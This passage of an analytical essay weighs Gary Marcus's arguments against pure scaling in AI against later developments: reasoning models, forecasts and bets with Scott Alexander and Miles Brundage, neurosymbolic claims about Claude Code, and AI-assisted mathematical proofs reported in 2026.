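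The river-crossing objection is decisive for those puzzles. The objection about length works for fifteen discs but much less well for eight, which take only 255 moves. Occasional slips don't explain the drop either. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so a model that slips at a constant rate and solves seven discs 80% of the time should solve eight about 64% of the time ($0.8^2$). Something else went wrong, perhaps that models cut long lists short. Marcus conceded that many people fail at eight discs too, but replied that general AI ought to be as reliable as a calculator. That standard is reasonable for a product, but it no longer tests understanding, since people can understand the puzzle and still make mistakes.

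Much stronger evidence on the other side came a month later, in July 2025, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of their reasoning models had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Both scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new that year, so the models couldn't have memorised the solutions. Graders marked the models' written proofs, not just their final answers.

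This result is very hard to reconcile with the essay's remark that such systems "can regurgitate knowledge". A model that could only repeat what it had read would not write five correct proofs for new problems this hard. However, the result is weaker evidence about everyday judgement, because the problems were well defined, unlike a story about a lawyer in a bathing suit. It also doesn't confirm Sutskever's claim about prediction alone. Companies train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, and the final score doesn't show how much of the skill came from predicting text.

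### Was GPT-2 a test of Locke?

Marcus thought GPT-2 had tested empiricism. In this sense, empiricism holds that a system with very little built in can become intelligent by learning, and that this is how people become intelligent.

Even GPT-2 was a partial success on the first claim. Marcus recalled that the psychologist Jeffrey Elman's networks of the 1990s, which learned from eight million times less data than GPT-2, worked with sentences like "woman smash plate". GPT-2 wrote pages of grammatical English with no built-in syntax trees, nouns or verbs. This was a striking result because grammar was central to the case for nativism. Chomsky's followers had long argued that children could not learn grammar without inborn knowledge of it. Marcus praised GPT-2's fluency but gave it little weight in his verdict.

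In *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language* (2023), Steven Piantadosi argued that language models had learned syntax and much about meaning from text, and that this disproved the claim that such learning requires an innate grammar. Roni Katzir replied the same year that the models are poor theories of human language. He argued that they still mishandle some constructions after training on far more text than any child gets, and that they don't explain why the world's languages share the patterns they do.

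Chomsky and two co-authors had made the related objection in The New York Times that such programs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as humanly possible ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained small GPT-2 models on English and on versions of English that they had shuffled, reversed or fitted with rules based on counting words. The models learned ordinary English best. So transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, have inherent biases, some of which suit human language.

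The importance of architecture fits Marcus's earlier work. His 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* argued that the successful neural networks of the time often carried out symbolic rules, sometimes without their designers noticing. The orbit experiments also support him on this point. Vafa and colleagues note that another team recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) follows up on the failure and argues that built-in biases guide which world model a transformer learns. Some inborn structure can evidently make learning much easier, but that is a weaker claim than saying learning can't succeed without it.

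The second claim, about people, depends largely on how much data a learner needs. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age thirteen. GPT-2 learned from roughly a hundred times as many, and Llama-2 from two trillion tokens. A model that needs that much text shows that grammar can be learned from text, but not that a three-year-old learns it that way.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, narrows this gap. Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported in 2023 that the first round's winning systems beat models trained on trillions of words on the organisers' tests of grammar and other language skills. That badly weakens the argument that child-sized input is too little to learn grammar from. But the winners trained on the same text many times, which no child does, and in the 2024 round the systems that used more computing power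 generally did better. The organisers also invited entries that learned from images as well as text, which is closer to a child's situation, but in 2024 none of those beat the organisers' baseline models.

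## Whether scaling was enough

Marcus ended his essay on GPT-2 by advising people to consider investing in different approaches. His paper *The Next Decade in AI* described the one he favoured in February 2020. Three months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, a much larger model that used the same approach as GPT-2.

### What Marcus wanted built

Marcus proposed four steps: a hybrid architecture, a large store of knowledge, reasoning, and cognitive models.

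The hybrid would combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the method ordinary computer programs use. Researchers call this combination neurosymbolic AI. A program can apply a rule such as $f(x) = x$ to any value of $x$, even one it has never processed, but a simple neural network may not be able to. Marcus described a network that learned to copy binary numbers from only even examples, which all end in 0. When given 1111, it returned 1110.

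The other three steps were more ambitious. Marcus wanted systems to hold millions of abstract facts, such as that liquid escapes from a broken bottle. The systems would learn most of these facts, but their designers would build in a framework for time, space and causality. The systems would also draw inferences from the facts and keep a running record of each situation, as a person does who hears that a shelf holds two books, then that a friend has added another, and pictures three.

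Marcus admitted that little of this existed. His best example of reasoning was Cyc, a database of common sense that Doug Lenat had started in 1984. It could draw subtle conclusions about *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the story into logic. Cyc had taken thousands of person-years, and Marcus conceded that the results so far were not compelling.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite lesson from the same history in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' knowledge. Scientific American reports that years later he still thought adding a hand-crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake". Marcus replied in 2020 that Sutton's examples came from closed problems such as board games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended.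 That reply was reasonable at the time, but Marcus was less careful when he wrote that expecting reasoning to emerge from ever larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle".

### A hundred times bigger

The scaling hypothesis is the view that scaling is enough to reach general intelligence, without a fundamentally new design. GPT-3 was a fairly clean test of it because it had 175 billion parameters but much the same design as GPT-2. GPT-3 could do some three-digit arithmetic and use a newly invented word in a sentence. It also answered many of the questions that GPT-2 had got wrong, though not reliably.

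Marcus had tried to answer this kind of objection in advance. While he was revising his paper, Google released Meena, a chatbot trained on 341 gigabytes of text, more than eight times GPT-2's 40. Meena named Avenged Sevenfold as both its favourite band and its least favourite. But it had only 2.6 billion parameters, less than twice as many as GPT-2, so it mainly tested the effect of more data.

In his 2022 follow-up, Alexander argued that a model's failure at one size is weak evidence that a larger model will fail. He put GPT-2 at roughly 1 billion parameters, GPT-3 at 100 billion and the human brain at 100 trillion, though he called the brain estimate irresponsible. By these figures, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He asked why anyone would conclude from this that no such system could ever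 match a brain.

Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the brain figure, only on the fact that performance was still rising. If GPT-2 could answer 20% of all reasoning questions and GPT-3 could answer 40%, some later model might answer all of them, or performance might level off at 70%. Alexander showed that whether scaling would succeed was an open question, which is enough to undermine the remark about a miracle. He acknowledged that he hadn't shown it would succeed.

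### Forecasts and bets

Marcus's best-known forecast is the title of an article he published in Nautilus in March 2022, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) recalls arguing in that article that more pretraining data and computing power alone would not cure hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), misalignment or errors of reasoning. A month after the article appeared, OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2, and its co-founder Greg Brockman posted a picture it had made from the prompt "deep learning hitting a wall".

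The title of Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" aged badly, since GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than GPT-3. His narrower argument, that scaling alone would not make models reliable, held up better, because larger models still hallucinated and made reasoning errors. In November 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen, who had a financial interest in AI progress, said that several models were hitting the same ceiling.

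Marcus's next forecast was the bet on GPT-4's failures that he offered Alexander in June 2022. He specified that GPT-4 had to have basically the same architecture as GPT-3 but more data, and that he and Davis would need unrestricted access. Marcus and Alexander both expected Marcus to win, but we would have learned little from that result. Two determined testers could find plenty of failures in a day whether the model failed one question in three or one in fifty.

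Alexander then published forecasts of his own, with probabilities.

| Alexander's forecast, 2022 | Chance | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | true in substance |
| Before 2030, a language model with few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | probably true |
| General AI, when it comes, will descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning | 90% | open |
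| The same, with no shift to deliberately added neurosymbolic parts | 66% | open |
| The same, with no further major shift of any kind | 40% | open, but doubtful |

The last row is closest to the plain scaling hypothesis, and Alexander gave it less than even odds. His view was closer to Marcus's than it appears from their exchange, and they disagreed mostly about the second-to-last row.

Alexander also bet money on image generators, as he described in *My Bet*. His opponent, a reader called Vitor, thought that programs like DALL-E could not reliably compose a scene without an internal model of the world. They agreed on five odd scenes, and Alexander would win if by June 2025 some program could draw at least three of them correctly, with ten tries at each. He announced victory after three months, then withdrew the claim when readers disputed the pictures. In July 2025 he reported that GPT-4o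 had drawn all five.

He won the bet fairly, but not quite as he had predicted. He had expected the winner to be a program "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different". DALL-E 2 made pictures by gradually removing noise from an image, whereas OpenAI built GPT-4o's image generation into a language model that produces a picture piece by piece. The result is stronger evidence against Vitor's view of what was possible than it is evidence that size alone was enough.

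Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, is still running. In December 2024 they listed ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to be worth taking. That was bold, since several of the tasks require prize-winning books, screenplays or science. Another task, converting published proofs into a form a computer can check, looks much easier now than it did in 2024.

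### Where the progress came from

Some of the progress after GPT-3 came from larger and better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public data sets and published methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data let a model reach the same performance with a twelfth of the computing power. Better designs and training methods cut the computing power needed by a further factor of 3.7. Patel and Han suspect that clean data matters less for big models, and that new designs helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

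Companies then began to train the finished predictor further. OpenAI had people write and rank answers, trained GPT-3 on the results, and called the new version InstructGPT. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. This weakens one of Alexander's examples. In his post, "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", he called the model he tested a bigger version of GPT-3. Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, so size probably wasn't what fixed those flubs.

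Reasoning models brought the next large gain. The clearest evidence is in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared how well models predict text after pretraining with how capable they are once training is finished. The figures below are for OpenAI's models and come from a Chinese report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A lower loss means better prediction, and the index combines many tests of ability.

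| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher, mostly because of reinforcement learning. With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to get further through a much larger pretraining run. It scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, so bigger pretraining still helped, but less than reinforcement learning did. This fits Epoch AI's finding in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

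Did pretraining hit a wall, then? For a while it may have looked that way from outside. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024 and then stayed there through three successive models, until February 2025. That period includes the month of Andreessen's remark. But in 2026 it fell again, from 0.250 in April to 0.225 in November, for a model that Anthropic has not released. That model also has the company's highest capability score. (Each company measures loss on its own text, so these figures can't be compared with OpenAI's.)

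Companies also gave models tools, so a model can now search the web, or write a program, run it and read the result. An agent uses these tools repeatedly, choosing each step based on the result of the last, which lets it work on a task for hours.

Kaplan concludes that better methods, rather than more computing power, have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and some of those were among the best in the world. This is evidence against the view that GPT-2's recipe needed only more computing power.

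It doesn't support the claim that scaling failed either. GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, so a model could use a hundred times as many and still stay well under Kaplan's figure. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Progress from scaling is also hard to separate from progress from new methods. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in a small training run but a great deal in a large one.

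Whether reinforcement learning counts as a "fundamentally new design" depends partly on how the phrase is defined. The network is still the same general type as GPT-2, and companies improve this kind of training, too, by spending more on it. But it rewards correct answers as well as likely words, whereas GPT-2's training rewarded only likely words. Either way, it isn't what Marcus had proposed, because nobody had to write down millions of facts about objects such as bottles.

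### Claude Code and the IF-THEN statements

Marcus thinks events have vindicated him anyway. In his July 2025 essay he argued that OpenAI's o3 was neurosymbolic because it could write and run Python, which is pure symbol manipulation. He also pointed to a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 that showed the model's score on a hard exam rising only slowly with more training but jumping when it could use tools.

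The chart is weaker evidence than Marcus suggests. Grok 4's tools included web search, and looking up an obscure fact isn't symbolic reasoning. He also noted that the units on the horizontal axis were unclear, which makes it hard to judge how quickly returns were diminishing.

Marcus went further in April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, much of it one enormous IF-THEN conditional. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he wrote. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

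Critics reply that a language model calling ordinary software is not the built-in symbolic reasoning he had asked for, and some accuse him of quietly narrowing his claim. That accusation is partly wrong, because he already counted Google Search and AlphaGo as hybrids in his 2020 paper. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players by combining neural networks with a conventional search through possible moves. By that standard, o3 with Python is a hybrid too. He had also said that a hybrid was necessary but not sufficient, and he still says so. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he claims only that the first of his four steps has happened.

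Marcus can also fairly claim to have been right in his disagreement with Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton said in 2018 that recent progress came from taking in data, "not from people putting programs inside". Companies now build programs into their AI systems, which improves them.

Other parts of the 2020 paper weaken the case that Marcus was vindicated. He wrote that there was "no obvious way to connect" transformers like GPT-2 to more sophisticated systems for reasoning, and he called their lack of cognitive models "bleak news" for anyone hoping to feed their output into such a system. Yet o3 and Claude Code do connect the two, with the language model writing a program that ordinary software runs. The connection turned out to be easy because large language models learned from text how to write code.

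The argument from IF-THEN statements also has a problem. Symbol manipulation underlies virtually all software, as Marcus points out, including the software that runs neural networks. If ordinary code around a network makes a system neurosymbolic, GPT-2 was neurosymbolic, since ordinary code picked each word and added it to the text. To show that the symbolic part is what makes Claude Code good, someone would have to put an older language model inside the same program and see how much worse it gets. Marcus reports no such test. He does say in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that "version 4.6" particularly impressed him, and 4.6 was the version number of the language model.

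The same essay describes a better experiment, in which researchers at Tufts University compared robot controllers on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural controller. It also solved a four-block version it hadn't seen before 78% of the time, while the neural controllers never did. This directly supports what Marcus has said about rules and generalisation. But the researchers built the hybrid for this kind of task, as he acknowledges, and he had hoped for a general system.

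Marcus's 2020 test for symbol manipulation was much stricter than looking for conventional code. He wrote that if a neural network one day succeeded, researchers should examine its parts. Finding parts that mapped onto variables and operations on variables would be a victory for symbols as well as for networks, while finding none would be a defeat for symbols. Reading the source code of the program around the network can't show whether such parts exist inside it.

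### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

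Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus didn't think current AI could have done it alone. The proof was about 250,000 pages long and, as far as he had heard, introduced no new techniques. It also depended on Lean and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. He compared the achievement to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little else.

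Marcus was right that the proof was a collaboration and that it didn't show general intelligence had arrived. But in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus's complaint about the proof's length was weakened three days after his essay, when a version of only 76,000 lines appeared. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed this version too.

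The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of the essay. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that people use every day for programming and writing.

Lean helps Marcus's case more. A symbolic system checked every step, and millions of unchecked lines of argument from a neural network would convince nobody. But while Lean can reject a false step and fill in some routine ones, it can't by itself choose which idea to try next, so Alpöge and Claude had to supply the ideas.

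Twelve days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic posted a result that fits Marcus's reading less well. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved transformation of a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space) maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. A five-page paper proves that the answer is no by giving a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the argument. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

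People still chose the problem and checked the answer, but here the model supplied the central idea, and the five-page answer is too short to be brute force. In 2020 Marcus wrote that transformers "reason poorly". That was true of GPT-2, which couldn't work out that A was bigger than C, but it doesn't plausibly describe a model that settled a question mathematicians had left open for decades.

Marcus's 2024 prediction that methods based on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields still holds. A computer can check a model's proofs thousands of times a day, but no comparable check exists for a contract negotiation or a medical diagnosis, where the right answer may take months to emerge and experts may still disagree.
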